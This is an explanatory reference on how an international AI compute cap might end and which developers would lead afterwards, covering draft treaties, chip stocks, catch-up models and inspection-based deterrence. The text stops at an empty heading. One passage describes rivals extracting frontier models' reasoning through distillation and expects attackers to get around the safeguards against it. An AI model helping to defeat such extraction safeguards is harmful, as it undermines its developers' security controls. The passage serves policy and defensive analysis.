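# How the way an AI compute cap ends affects which developers lead afterwards

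## What a compute cap is and the four ways it can end

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the compute, or computing power, that developers may use to train an AI model. Compute comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Engineers measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, called FLOP, and the largest runs exceed 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). Under an international cap, governments would agree to keep every developer on their territory below a fixed number of FLOP per model, and would check on one another.

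Such a cap might not last, and who leads afterwards depends partly on how it ends. If a state has secretly trained forbidden models, it starts ahead, and other states can only guess by how much. If the parties let the cap lapse on an agreed date, they can resume larger training runs at the same time, though some will own more chips and better models than others. The value of a head start depends on catch-up time, the months a follower needs to match a leader that has stopped advancing. No cap has ever been in force, so the evidence consists of draft treaties, formal models, scenarios, data on chips and training runs, and the record of arms control agreements.

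### Why treaties would limit compute

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a proposed treaty, with commentary. It was written for the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can do so safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues believe a superintelligence built with present methods would plausibly cause human extinction. They add that governments might support a halt for other reasons, such as fear of misuse or mass unemployment.

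Supporters of a compute cap would rather limit what a model can do than how much compute is used to train it. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, and by the time a test reveals a dangerous ability, the model already exists. They limit compute as a proxy because an inspector can calculate it before training from the number of chips, their speed and the running time.

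Chips are also easier to watch than software because frontier training needs thousands of them, they are expensive, and they pass through a few companies. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC fabricates them in Taiwan, and TSMC's machines come exclusively from the Dutch firm ASML.

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a state must report it before it starts, open the code and data to inspectors, and obtain written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs need no permission. A separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models made before the treaty. Scher and colleagues call all these numbers guesses that need more study.

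The ban's threshold would be lower than the compute developers have already used to train some models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and MIRI counts about 30 models that had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold to leave a margin for better algorithms.

A treaty's compute limit has little effect unless somebody can find the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the banned level of 10^24, at realistic but optimistic settings. At that rate, 100 chips would reach 10^24 in about four months, 1,000 in twelve days and 10,000 in little more than a day. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100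 they expect the search to be quite difficult. Some hidden clusters could therefore break the cap within weeks or months and still be hard to find.

For that reason the draft obliges states to move every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared, monitored facilities within 120 days. States may also request short-notice inspections of suspected sites, but every member of an Executive Council must consent. The council at first consists of the United States and China, so as the draft stands either country could block an inspection of itself. Each country would also gather its own intelligence.

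### What a cap leaves free

A cap that limits only training leaves developers free to run their existing models, look for better algorithms and build more chips. Drafts differ in how far they restrict these other activities. The differences matter later because any activity left unrestricted keeps changing how developers rank while the cap is in force.

The MIRI draft still allows existing models to run in monitored facilities, so a developer with a strong model when the cap begins can keep using and selling it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier and much shorter draft, is stricter. Its "Moratorium Threshold", also 10^24 FLOP, bars states from permitting the development, possession or use of systems above it. Read literally, that would ban many models now in use.

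Algorithmic progress is the larger gap. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that even a compute limit below common practice would not pause AI progress, because better data and methods would keep improving models. Of the two drafts, Miotti's does not ban research into algorithms, and he expects the parties to meet at least once a year and lower the threshold as methods improve. Scher and colleagues also let a technical body adjust the thresholds, but they restrict the research itself, including work on training methods that would sharply raise capability or cut the compute a model needs. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list. Enforcement relies heavily on interviews and whistleblowers, which Scher and colleagues consider workable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.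 It is still the weakest part of the scheme, because new algorithms can be devised without buildings or power use that inspectors could detect.

The MIRI draft allows chip production to continue only where inspectors can track each new chip from the factory to a declared site. The Executive Council may also limit annual production, so that no party can stockpile chips to speed up forbidden AI development after leaving the agreement. Scher and colleagues considered a stricter option, scrapping existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that then attempted a breakout (a move from obeying the cap to doing forbidden development) might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure. They chose the milder version to keep today's AI services running, but they acknowledge the concern that a breakout could then be fast.

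### Where international agreement stands

No binding compute cap exists. As of late November 2026, the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither commitment covers the size of training runs.

The talks go back to September, when President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the title is less significant than it sounds. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the two sides would compare ways of testing advanced models before release and open a direct line for alerts (Business Standard, *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*, 2026).

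In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi added an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions involving AI. No written statement after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Two days before the summit opened, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

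MIRI sketches a path to its treaty that starts with joint promises about how the two countries will use AI, then moves on to secure channels between officials. The autumn's agreements look like fragments of those early steps. On MIRI's path, the two governments would also track chips, disclose their most consequential systems and notify each other of major training runs before anyone negotiates a limit. The published terms include none of these measures.

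### Four endings

If a compute cap came into force, it could end because a party is caught cheating, a party announces its withdrawal, loopholes gradually erode the cap, or the parties agree to let it expire.

The endings differ in three ways. The first is secrecy, or whether forbidden work began before the other parties knew of it. Whoever does hidden work gains months of progress before rivals respond. The second is lawfulness, or whether the departure followed the treaty's own terms or general treaty law. Most treaties require notice, so a lawful exit normally comes with a date that other states can plan around. The third is common release, or whether every party is freed from the cap on the same day, so that no developer has to stay under it while a rival exceeds it.

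In discovered cheating, a party runs a covert programme (forbidden development hidden from the other parties) and the others find it. In announced withdrawal, a party gives formal notice and leaves, while the rest remain bound unless they also withdraw. In gradual erosion, the text stays in force, but developers use permitted means to reach the capabilities the cap was supposed to prevent. In expiry by mutual agreement, the parties let the term run out or end the cap early. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, allows them to end it at any time if they all agree.

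| Ending | Did forbidden work begin before others knew? | Was the departure lawful? | Do all parties become free on the same day? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered cheating | Yes | No | No |
| Announced withdrawal | No | Yes | No, only the state that leaves |
| Gradual erosion through loopholes | No, the work is permitted | Nobody departs | No, the text stays in force |
| Expiry by mutual agreement | No | Yes | Yes |

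A real treaty can end through several of these steps in sequence. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, citing Russian non-compliance. That withdrawal led to the end of the treaty for everyone, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by it. If a compute cap ended this way, it would make sense to classify the ending by its first step, the cheating, because the hidden work sets the head start and the later formal steps do not shorten it.

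The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 mixed the types in another way. According to Finke, one signatory's notice was enough to end it for all of them within two years, so one state's lawful exit released them all together. Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty before the treaty expired, without formally leaving. An open breach of a compute cap, without notice, would not exactly fit any row of the table, but it would affect who leads afterwards in the same way as a withdrawal with no notice period.

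### Relaxation is not an ending

Most people who propose a cap expect to loosen it eventually. Finke distinguishes relaxation conditions, which raise the limit and move the agreement into its next phase once met, from termination conditions, which end the agreement permanently. Finke imagines a series of gradual increases, during which the parties remain bound and inspections continue. The higher limit applies to everyone at the same time, but developers with spare chips can use the extra allowance sooner.

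Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for lifting restrictions, including a years-long record of success in alignment research (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) and a globally monitored project to continue development. Finke's survey of eight treaty regimes, from nuclear arms to the ozone layer, found none that specified the conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. The treaties' exit clauses deal mainly with a state that wants to leave before the goal is met.

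Relaxing a cap until it constrains nobody amounts to terminating it, as Finke notes. Finke proposes a five-year agreement during which a new organisation drafts the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions, they may extend the agreement for two years or terminate it, so a failed relaxation could turn into an expiry at short notice.

### Two hard cases

A state might prepare in secret for years, then give proper notice, wait out the notice period and leave. Because the exit itself is lawful, it counts as an announced withdrawal, unless the treaty forbade the preparation, in which case it should count as cheating. Under the MIRI draft, an undeclared cluster or a hidden programme of restricted research is a violation, so a state that had either would be cheating even though it gave notice. Training engineers or adding power plants is legal, so a state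 that did only this would have made an announced withdrawal, however well prepared it was. Miotti's draft would also allow secret work on better algorithms short of human-level AI, so the same conduct could be cheating under one treaty and lawful preparation under the other.

The other parties may also never learn that the leaver was breaking the cap before it withdrew. They would then treat the exit as an ordinary withdrawal and date the leaver's head start from the notice, though it began years earlier. The nearest precedent is North Korea, which withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Scher and colleagues mention its undeclared plutonium production, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency required a special inspection. Many parties still do not recognise the withdrawal, so the lawfulness of an exit can remain in dispute for decades.

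The other case is a cap that no one has left but that no longer constrains anyone. The table classifies this as erosion, but a cap that still works would give nearly the same answers: no hidden work, no departure and no release. The difference is whether developers under the limit can now build what it was meant to prevent. The MIRI draft lets its technical body check this by testing models from permitted runs. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite, then after about two years a permitted run would match one that took ten times the limit at signing.

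A cap can fail in that sense and still constrain developers. Larger runs would still produce better models, and the developers with the most chips would want them, so those developers would jump ahead if the cap were abolished. If no developer wanted a run larger than the limit allows, formally ending the cap would change little. The ranking of developers on that day would be the one that had formed while the treaty was in force.

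## What puts a developer ahead when a cap ends

When a cap ends, the best-placed developer is the one that can soonest train a stronger model than its rivals have. How soon it can do so depends on what it has kept: chips, data centres with enough electricity, the weights of earlier models (the numbers that make up a trained model), research staff, unpublished methods and training data. A developer that lacks one of these must build, buy or copy it, which could take anywhere from days to decades.

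### What takes longest to rebuild

Chips take the longest to replace for a country that cannot buy them freely. *2028* (Anthropic, 2026) cites an analysis that puts the total processing power of the chips made by China's Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 2% in 2027. At its 2026 rate, Huawei would need 25 years to match Nvidia's output for that year. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, competes with Chinese developers and argues for tighter export controls, so it has an interest in the figures. If they are roughly right, a Chinese developer that was short of chips when a cap began would probably still be short when it ended, unless the treaty also limited chip production elsewhere. Data centres take less time. Finke gives 4 months for the fastest frontier site so far and 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt site.

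Anyone with enough chips can reproduce a model's weights quickly. At the chip speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about four days, but under a cap of 10^24 FLOP nobody could legally do so. Strong weights from before the treaty would therefore give a developer an advantage that rivals could not legally match, and most of it would disappear soon after the cap ended.

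The time needed to rebuild a research team is harder to estimate. Scher and colleagues estimate that few people have the relevant skills, so a developer that let its staff leave during a long cap might struggle to replace them. China has a better supply of researchers than of chips. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and more and more of them stay to work there.

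Unpublished methods and new data give only a temporary lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes Chinese developers as "drafting" behind American ones, as a cyclist does behind another rider. They learn from stolen secrets, blog posts, gossip and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Data also spreads because leading developers pay a premium for the newest datasets and practice environments, which the sellers often offer more widely and at far lower prices some months later. After a cap of several years, a developer could expect little advantage from the methods and data it had at the start, and would need to have kept finding new ones.

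### Turning chips from customers to training

During a cap, a developer can keep earning money from its chips by running existing models for customers, as the MIRI draft allows. When the cap ends, it can move some of those chips to training. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a developer that divides one stock of chips among customers, research on stronger models and safety research. Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool".

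How much a developer gains from moving its customers' chips to research depends on how many chips those customers were using. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from at most 38% in 2025. Had Anthropic moved all of that 27% to research, its compute not serving customers would have grown by little more than a third. OpenAI put about half of its compute spending into research and development in 2025, so the same move could have roughly doubled its research compute. In Gan's model, research speed is assumed to rise with the square root of compute, so doubling compute would make progress about 41% faster.

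The reserve would probably be larger after a cap. With large training runs forbidden, developers would have more chips to offer customers, as long as customers wanted them. In a comparable case in Gan's model, research on stronger models is complete and the share of chips serving customers rises from 45% to as much as 95%. If its fleet had stayed the same size, a developer at 95% could return half its chips to research on the day the cap ended and still serve as many customers as it did before the cap.

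In practice the switch would take longer than a day. Pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of building a model, requires months of planning and dedicated hardware, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026). A developer that finished planning before the cap ended would start first, even if a rival owned just as many chips. Some chips may also be poorly suited to the new work. Anthropic warns in the same filing that it may be left with unsuitable leased or dedicated infrastructure if its needs change. Similarly, infrastructure built to serve customers during a long cap could be a poor fit for training afterwards.

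Many developers also depend on chips they do not own. Anthropic has committed to lease a large set of chips for five years. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* explains that a separate company borrows money to buy the equipment, which serves as collateral, and repays the loan from Anthropic's lease payments. A developer with such a lease cannot stop serving customers for long unless it has another source of cash. Other rental deals can end sooner. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity in its Colossus and Colossus II data centres, but either company can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026).

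### The field in late 2026

If a cap began now, American developers would enter it with better models than Chinese developers. Finke, citing the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the calendar lag between American and Chinese models at about seven months. Calendar lag is the time since the leader had the follower's current capability. 80,000 Hours puts it at six and a half months. Chan, testifying to a House committee in April 2026, said only "several months or more".

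These figures agree partly because several draw on Epoch AI, which dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk argues that this understates the American lead, since OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before release, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. It adds about two months to the lead, based on a personal estimate.

Estimates for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, vary more. Mozilla estimated in September that they were three to six months behind the best models. By November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the gap could be growing to nine months because Chinese developers were losing access to rented chips abroad and American developers were making distillation harder. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the open-weight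 and Chinese lags should be similar. Mozilla's range is nonetheless below Epoch AI's seven months, which shows how much the estimates depend on which tests are used and how they are weighted.

Chip stocks are even less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China's smuggled chips had the capacity of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total and 3% of the world's. Those proportions imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents and the world about 22 million. Both totals are rough, because the smuggling estimate has a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, and they leave out chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

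80,000 Hours gives a larger ratio, saying the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power. But by Epoch AI's figures, all countries outside China together had only about ten times China's stock at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk uses the same factor of 16 to compare only the compute, including rented chips, available to top American and Chinese developers, which fits Epoch AI's figures better. The size of single sites also matters, because a large training run needs many chips working together. Developers are now planning data centres of a gigawatt each.

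### Three measures of a lead

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) separates three quantities that people often call "the lead". The capability gap is the distance between two models on a scale of ability. Calendar lag is a length of time, as above. Catch-up time is how long the leader could stop completely and still be ahead.

When progress speeds up or slows down, the same lag in months can mean a different gap in capability. Gan's scale of capability runs from 0, where AI systems can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, where they surpass human scientists in every field. A developer at full speed takes 18 months to cover the scale, but only about three of those months to cover the second half. A follower three months behind would therefore trail by half the scale at the end of the 18 months. On Gan's formula, the leader covers only about 4% of the scale in the first three months,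 so the same lag would be a much smaller gap at that point. A difference in test scores also doesn't show how many months apart two developers are. In November, according to Tom's Hardware, the best American model scored 65 on one widely used index and the best Chinese model scored 47, but that 18-point difference can't be read as a number of months.

Followers that are the same number of months behind can also take different amounts of time to catch up. Gan calculates how long several followers, all six months behind, would need to catch up with a leader that has stopped. One that learns mostly from the leader needs 12 months. One that keeps pace entirely through its own research needs 6.0 months, or 4.4 months if it also has as much compute as the leader.

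A cap can push the three measures in different directions. Suppose one country is six months behind another, and both stop training stronger models for two years. The capability gap stays the same. The calendar lag grows to 30 months, because the leader reached the follower's present level 30 months ago. Catch-up time gets shorter, since the follower can buy more chips while it waits. Only catch-up time measures how long a government could keep its own training paused after the other side resumed before losing its lead.

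### How long a stopped leader stays ahead

Gan's first proposition explains why catch-up can take longer than the calendar lag suggests. The follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, *a*. Diffusion, meaning progress from methods the leader developed first, closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, *d*. When the gap is *G*, the follower closes it at a rate of *a* + *d* × *G* per month.

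If the leader stops, the gap shrinks at exactly that speed. With a starting gap of *G₀*, the gap after *t* months is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/d) × e^(−d × t) − a/d.

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time *T*:

T = ln(1 + u) / d, where u = d × G₀ / a.

The quantity *u* is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If *u* is 4, the follower is getting four times as much from diffusion as from its own research.

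To connect this with the calendar lag, Gan assumes that the follower was keeping pace with the leader beforehand. The lag is then the gap divided by the follower's speed, *G₀* / (*a* + *d* × *G₀*). Dividing *T* by the lag gives a ratio that depends only on *u*:

T / lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u.

With no diffusion the ratio is 1, and a six-month lag lasts six months. The ratio grows without limit as diffusion becomes more important.

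A six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time give a ratio of 2, which makes *u* about 3.9. *d* is then about ln(4.9) / 12, or 0.132. The follower therefore closes roughly 13% of the remaining gap each month through diffusion, which supplies about 80% of its progress at first. The table shows the gap over time, starting at 100 points on the day the leader stops.

| Months after the leader stops | Gap remaining (points) | Follower's speed (points a month) |
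|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 59 | 11.2 |
| 6 | 31 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 12 | 5.0 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 |

At its original speed, the follower would have closed the gap in six months. In that time it closes only about two-thirds of it, because it has less and less left to copy. For the last part of the gap, it depends mostly on its own research.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Gan takes the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios, and uses them to infer the strength of diffusion, which nobody has measured directly. The AI Futures Project's range for the lag is four to eight months. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, the share of progress that comes from diffusion falls from 94% with a four-month lag to 58% with an eight-month lag. The paper dates from November 2026, so other researchers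 have had little time to test it.

Some outside evidence suggests that diffusion matters. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, that the American advantage in compute should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead by about half. This is a large effect, but the estimate is based on thin data about distillation and does not measure the same thing as Gan's *d*.

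Based on the chip figures, 12 months may be too long. In Gan's more detailed version of the model, where research accelerates as AI improves, the follower's own research is as strong as 1.7% of the leader's compute would make it. If Chinese developers have a sixteenth of the compute of the top American ones, about 6%, and spend it in similar proportions, their own research would run at about a quarter of the leader's speed under Gan's square-root rule. In Gan's calculations, a follower close to that strength catches up in about nine months.

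Better security would slow rivals' catch-up. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to extract it. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90% to 99% less data, but it expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens catch-up from 12 to 14.9 months.

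### When the leader slows down

If the leader keeps advancing at a speed *v* instead of stopping, the gap changes by *v* − *a* − *d* × *G* each month and approaches (*v* − *a*) / *d*. Gan's second proposition follows from the sign of that limit. If *v* is at least as large as *a*, the gap never reaches zero, so the follower never overtakes. If *v* is smaller than *a*, the follower eventually overtakes, provided both keep going. Diffusion doesn't affect whether the follower overtakes, because a follower that has drawn level has nothing left to copy.

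In the worked case, the leader would need to advance by only 3.4 points a month, about a fifth of its earlier speed, to stay in front indefinitely. But its lead would shrink to about 20 points after a year at that speed, and if it then stopped, it would be caught in about four and a half months instead of 12.

In the more detailed version of the model, where both sides' compute grows at the same rate, the leader keeps its place if it spends at least 0.86% of its compute on research into stronger models. This threshold is low because the follower's research is very weak in Gan's calibration. It would be higher if the follower had more chips or better researchers.

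### The leading state and the leading developer

A treaty binds states, but companies train the models. The lag of about seven months is the gap between the best American model and the best Chinese one, whichever companies made them, but each country's chips are spread over many companies and uses. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim argued in April 2025 that a chip shortage hurts a country's whole AI industry more than it hurts any single training run. A country with few chips may still produce one excellent model but struggle to serve it widely.

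That model depends on how many chips one project can use. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, an older scenario essay, put China's share of the world's advanced compute at 15%. It gave DeepSeek barely 1%, OpenAI 5% to 10%, and Google about 15%. In the scenario, China pools two-thirds of its compute in one national project while American compute stays divided among developers. Those shares are out of date, but pooling would still matter. Two-thirds of China's estimated stock at the end of 2025 would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, roughly twice what Epoch AI says the American developer xAI had at the time. The United States would still have more chips than any other country, but the largest single project might be Chinese.

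The lead can also pass from one developer to another while the balance between countries stays the same. American and Chinese developers would need income to keep their chips and staff through a long cap, and 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. A state could make up the shortfall for a developer it wanted to preserve. In the United States, SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic and also develops its own Grok models. If SpaceX gave its 90 days' notice to end the rental shortly before a cap ended and kept the capacity for itself, the American stock of chips would not change, but Anthropic would start the next round of training with fewer chips and SpaceX with more.

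## Warning time and the response of compliant states

If a rival starts breaking the cap, a state that is ahead keeps its lead as long as it resumes development before the rival catches up. Whether it can do so depends on how soon it detects the violation, how fast it can restart training, and how many chips the rival had when the violation began.

### The exposure test

Suppose a follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped development, and the leader discovers the follower's covert programme after seven. The detection delay, from the start of the forbidden work until compliant states recognise it, is seven months. The leader's warning time, from learning that the cap is failing until the follower catches up, is the remaining five. If the leader takes two months to decide on a response and resume development (its restart delay), it has three months to spare. If it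 takes six, the follower will already have passed it.

Recognising a breach can take longer than noticing something odd. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of how to verify START, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons. It treated collecting information, judging whether the cheating mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time as separate tasks. For a compute cap, the detection delay includes the first two. If a satellite image shows an unexplained data centre, the delay lasts until officials agree on what the image shows.

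Gan models a complete pause in research on stronger models, which a follower secretly breaks. The leader stays paused until it has detected the breach and responded, or until the agreed pause runs out, whichever comes first. It restarts with its lead intact if

min(detection delay + restart delay, months left in the pause) < catch-up time.

The gap closes as it would behind any leader that has stopped, so some of it remains until the catch-up time. A leader that restarts before then stays ahead if it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research.

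Gan's condition covers secret breakouts and has no term for notice. The test applied in the rest of this reference adds one, which is an extension made here and not part of Gan's model:

exposure = detection delay + restart delay − notice period, and never less than zero.

The compliant side keeps its lead if its exposure is shorter than the rival's catch-up time. If the cap has a fixed end date, exposure cannot last longer than the months remaining until that date. When a state announces its exit in advance, others can decide and prepare while it is still bound, so the notice period is subtracted from their delay. Exposure cannot fall below zero, because a state that finishes preparing early must still wait until it is free to train. Subtracting the full notice period understates exposure if the leaver starts forbidden work during that period, or if the treaty keeps the other parties bound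 after the leaver is free.

A state can pass the test and still lose most of its lead. If the catch-up time is 12 months and the exposure is nine, the state keeps about 12% of its original lead under the constant-speed formula, and it could stop for only three more months before being caught.

Failing the test does not always mean losing the lead for good either. In one of Gan's calculations, a follower breaks out on the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader waits until the end. The follower overtakes, but it then has only its own research to rely on, which runs at about 13% of the leader's speed. The leader still reaches the top of Gan's capability scale first, in month 39.6. The test therefore matters most if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example if a state could use it before either side reaches the top of the scale.

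The test also assumes that the compliant state was ahead. If the leader cheats, a compliant follower has no lead to keep and must respond before the gap becomes decisive. Gan's main example assumes that the follower has 12 months to do so.

### Why the window shrinks while everyone complies

Gan defines the response window as the time a compliant state has to detect a breakout. It equals the rival's catch-up time minus the restart delay. With no restart delay, the window in Gan's main example starts at 12 months and shrinks to 8.61 months after one year of full compliance and 5.74 months after two, although neither side has improved its models and the capability gap is unchanged.

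A follower that breaks out later catches up faster because the stock of chips keeps growing. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months, with or without a pause. A follower that breaks out after a year starts from the same AI model and faces the same gap as it would have at the start of the pause, but it has four times the chips and, by Gan's square-root rule, does its own research twice as fast. After two years, its research is four times as fast. Catch-up time falls by less than these speedups imply because extra chips do not speed up diffusion in Gan's model.

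Gan's first corollary is that, as long as compute keeps growing, catch-up time falls towards zero, so a fixed standard for detection eventually fails. Suppose inspectors can reliably find a covert programme within ten months. That is soon enough for a breakout at the start of the pause, but if one begins in month 12, they would report it more than a month after the follower had overtaken the leader.

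The speed of this decline depends on how many chips companies keep buying. Gan treats compute growth as given, but a cap might well discourage companies from buying chips they could not use for training. If stocks stopped growing, the window would stay the same length however long the cap lasted. The MIRI draft allows a limit on annual chip production, which would slow the growth of stocks. Miotti's draft permits research on algorithms, which could shorten the window further, because a covert programme would start with better methods as well as more chips.

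Rivals that are more alike start with less time. The table keeps the follower six months behind and gives it progressively stronger research of its own.

| Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Share of its early progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start (months) | After 12 months of compliance | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (Gan's main example) | 81% | 12.0 | 8.61 | 5.74 |
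| 27% | 61% | 9.1 | 5.91 | 3.55 |
| 71% | 0% | 6.0 | 3.26 | 1.71 |
| 100% (equal compute) | 0% | 4.4 | 2.37 | 1.22 |

By ChinaTalk's compute figures, the 27% row is closest to the current balance between top American and Chinese developers. Two years into a pause, an American government facing such a rival would have under four months to respond.

When two countries have equally good models, a secret advance puts the cheater in front immediately, so catch-up time is zero and no response can come soon enough. Gan then asks how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead equals the progress a developer makes in its first 12 months at full speed, the compliant side has 12 months to respond at the start of the pause, 7.02 months a year in and 3.86 months two years in.

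### What it takes to deter a breakout

A timely response protects a lead after someone has cheated. Gan also asks whether two countries would pay for enough inspection to make cheating unattractive, and uses a small game in which each country chooses to pause or advance. Each values survival at 1, sole strategic control at 4, and equally shared control at 2. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A catastrophe destroys everything of value, and becomes more likely with each country that advances.

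| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond in time | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both comply | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Gan acknowledges that there is no evidence for setting the values of survival and control, so the results show how the factors interact but cannot predict what governments would do.

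Without inspections, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. If its rival complies, it gets a payoff of 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by complying. If its rival advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by complying. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both complied.

Inspections make a successful breakout less likely. A cheater gets 3.2 if nobody detects the breakout within the response window. If inspectors detect it in time, the rival restarts and the cheater gets 1.0, the payoff of a race. With a chance *p* of timely detection, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2 × *p* on average. That falls to 2.5, the value of complying, when *p* is 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%. This threshold is low because, compared with complying, a cheater gains only 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails.

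At that level of inspection, a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. The threat is meant to make cheating not worth the risk, but a government that miscalculated, or wanted control more than Gan assumes, might cheat anyway and would probably succeed. If sole control were worth 8 instead of 4, deterrence would require a 50% chance of timely detection under Gan's formulas.

Inspection also has to leave each country better off than racing would. In the model, inspectors make findings at random, at an average rate of *m* a month while a country is cheating, so the chance of a finding within *w* months is 1 − e^(−m × w). For a 32% chance within 12 months, *m* must be about 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. Inspection at that rate lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, or 0.86, leaving it with 1.64, which is still more than the 1.0 it would get from racing.

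A country will give up at most its entire gain from cooperating, 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, which can support 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556, findings a month. Gan's fourth proposition is that an agreement can hold if and only if the rate of findings needed for deterrence is no higher than the rate both countries are willing to support. Deterrence needs a higher rate when the window is shorter, and the two rates are equal at a critical window of ln(2.2 / 1.5) / 0.0556, or 6.89 months.

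In Gan's main example, the follower's window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9, the last date at which the agreement holds. By month 24, the necessary inspections would cost 1.80 and leave each country with a payoff of 0.70, so both would rather race. The proposition shows only that cooperation is possible, even before month 18.9. Mutual racing remains a stable outcome throughout, because neither country wants to pause alone.

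The date moves a great deal when the inputs change.

| Change to Gan's main example | Last month at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never holds |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's speed | 8.0 |
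| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |
| Both countries are equal, and 12 months of progress is a decisive lead | 12.4 |

Gan's main example sets the restart delay to zero, but large training runs need months of planning, and a government would first have to decide to authorise one. Each of the first two months of delay shortens the agreement by about four months. A delay of more than about five months rules out the agreement from the start, because the critical window is 6.9 months (12 minus 5.1).

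Achieving more safety than deterrence requires is difficult in this example. To cut a breakout's chance of success to 10%, inspectors would need about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the highest rate either country would accept. At the highest rate both would accept, a breakout on the first day would still succeed about half the time.

### What a compliant state can do

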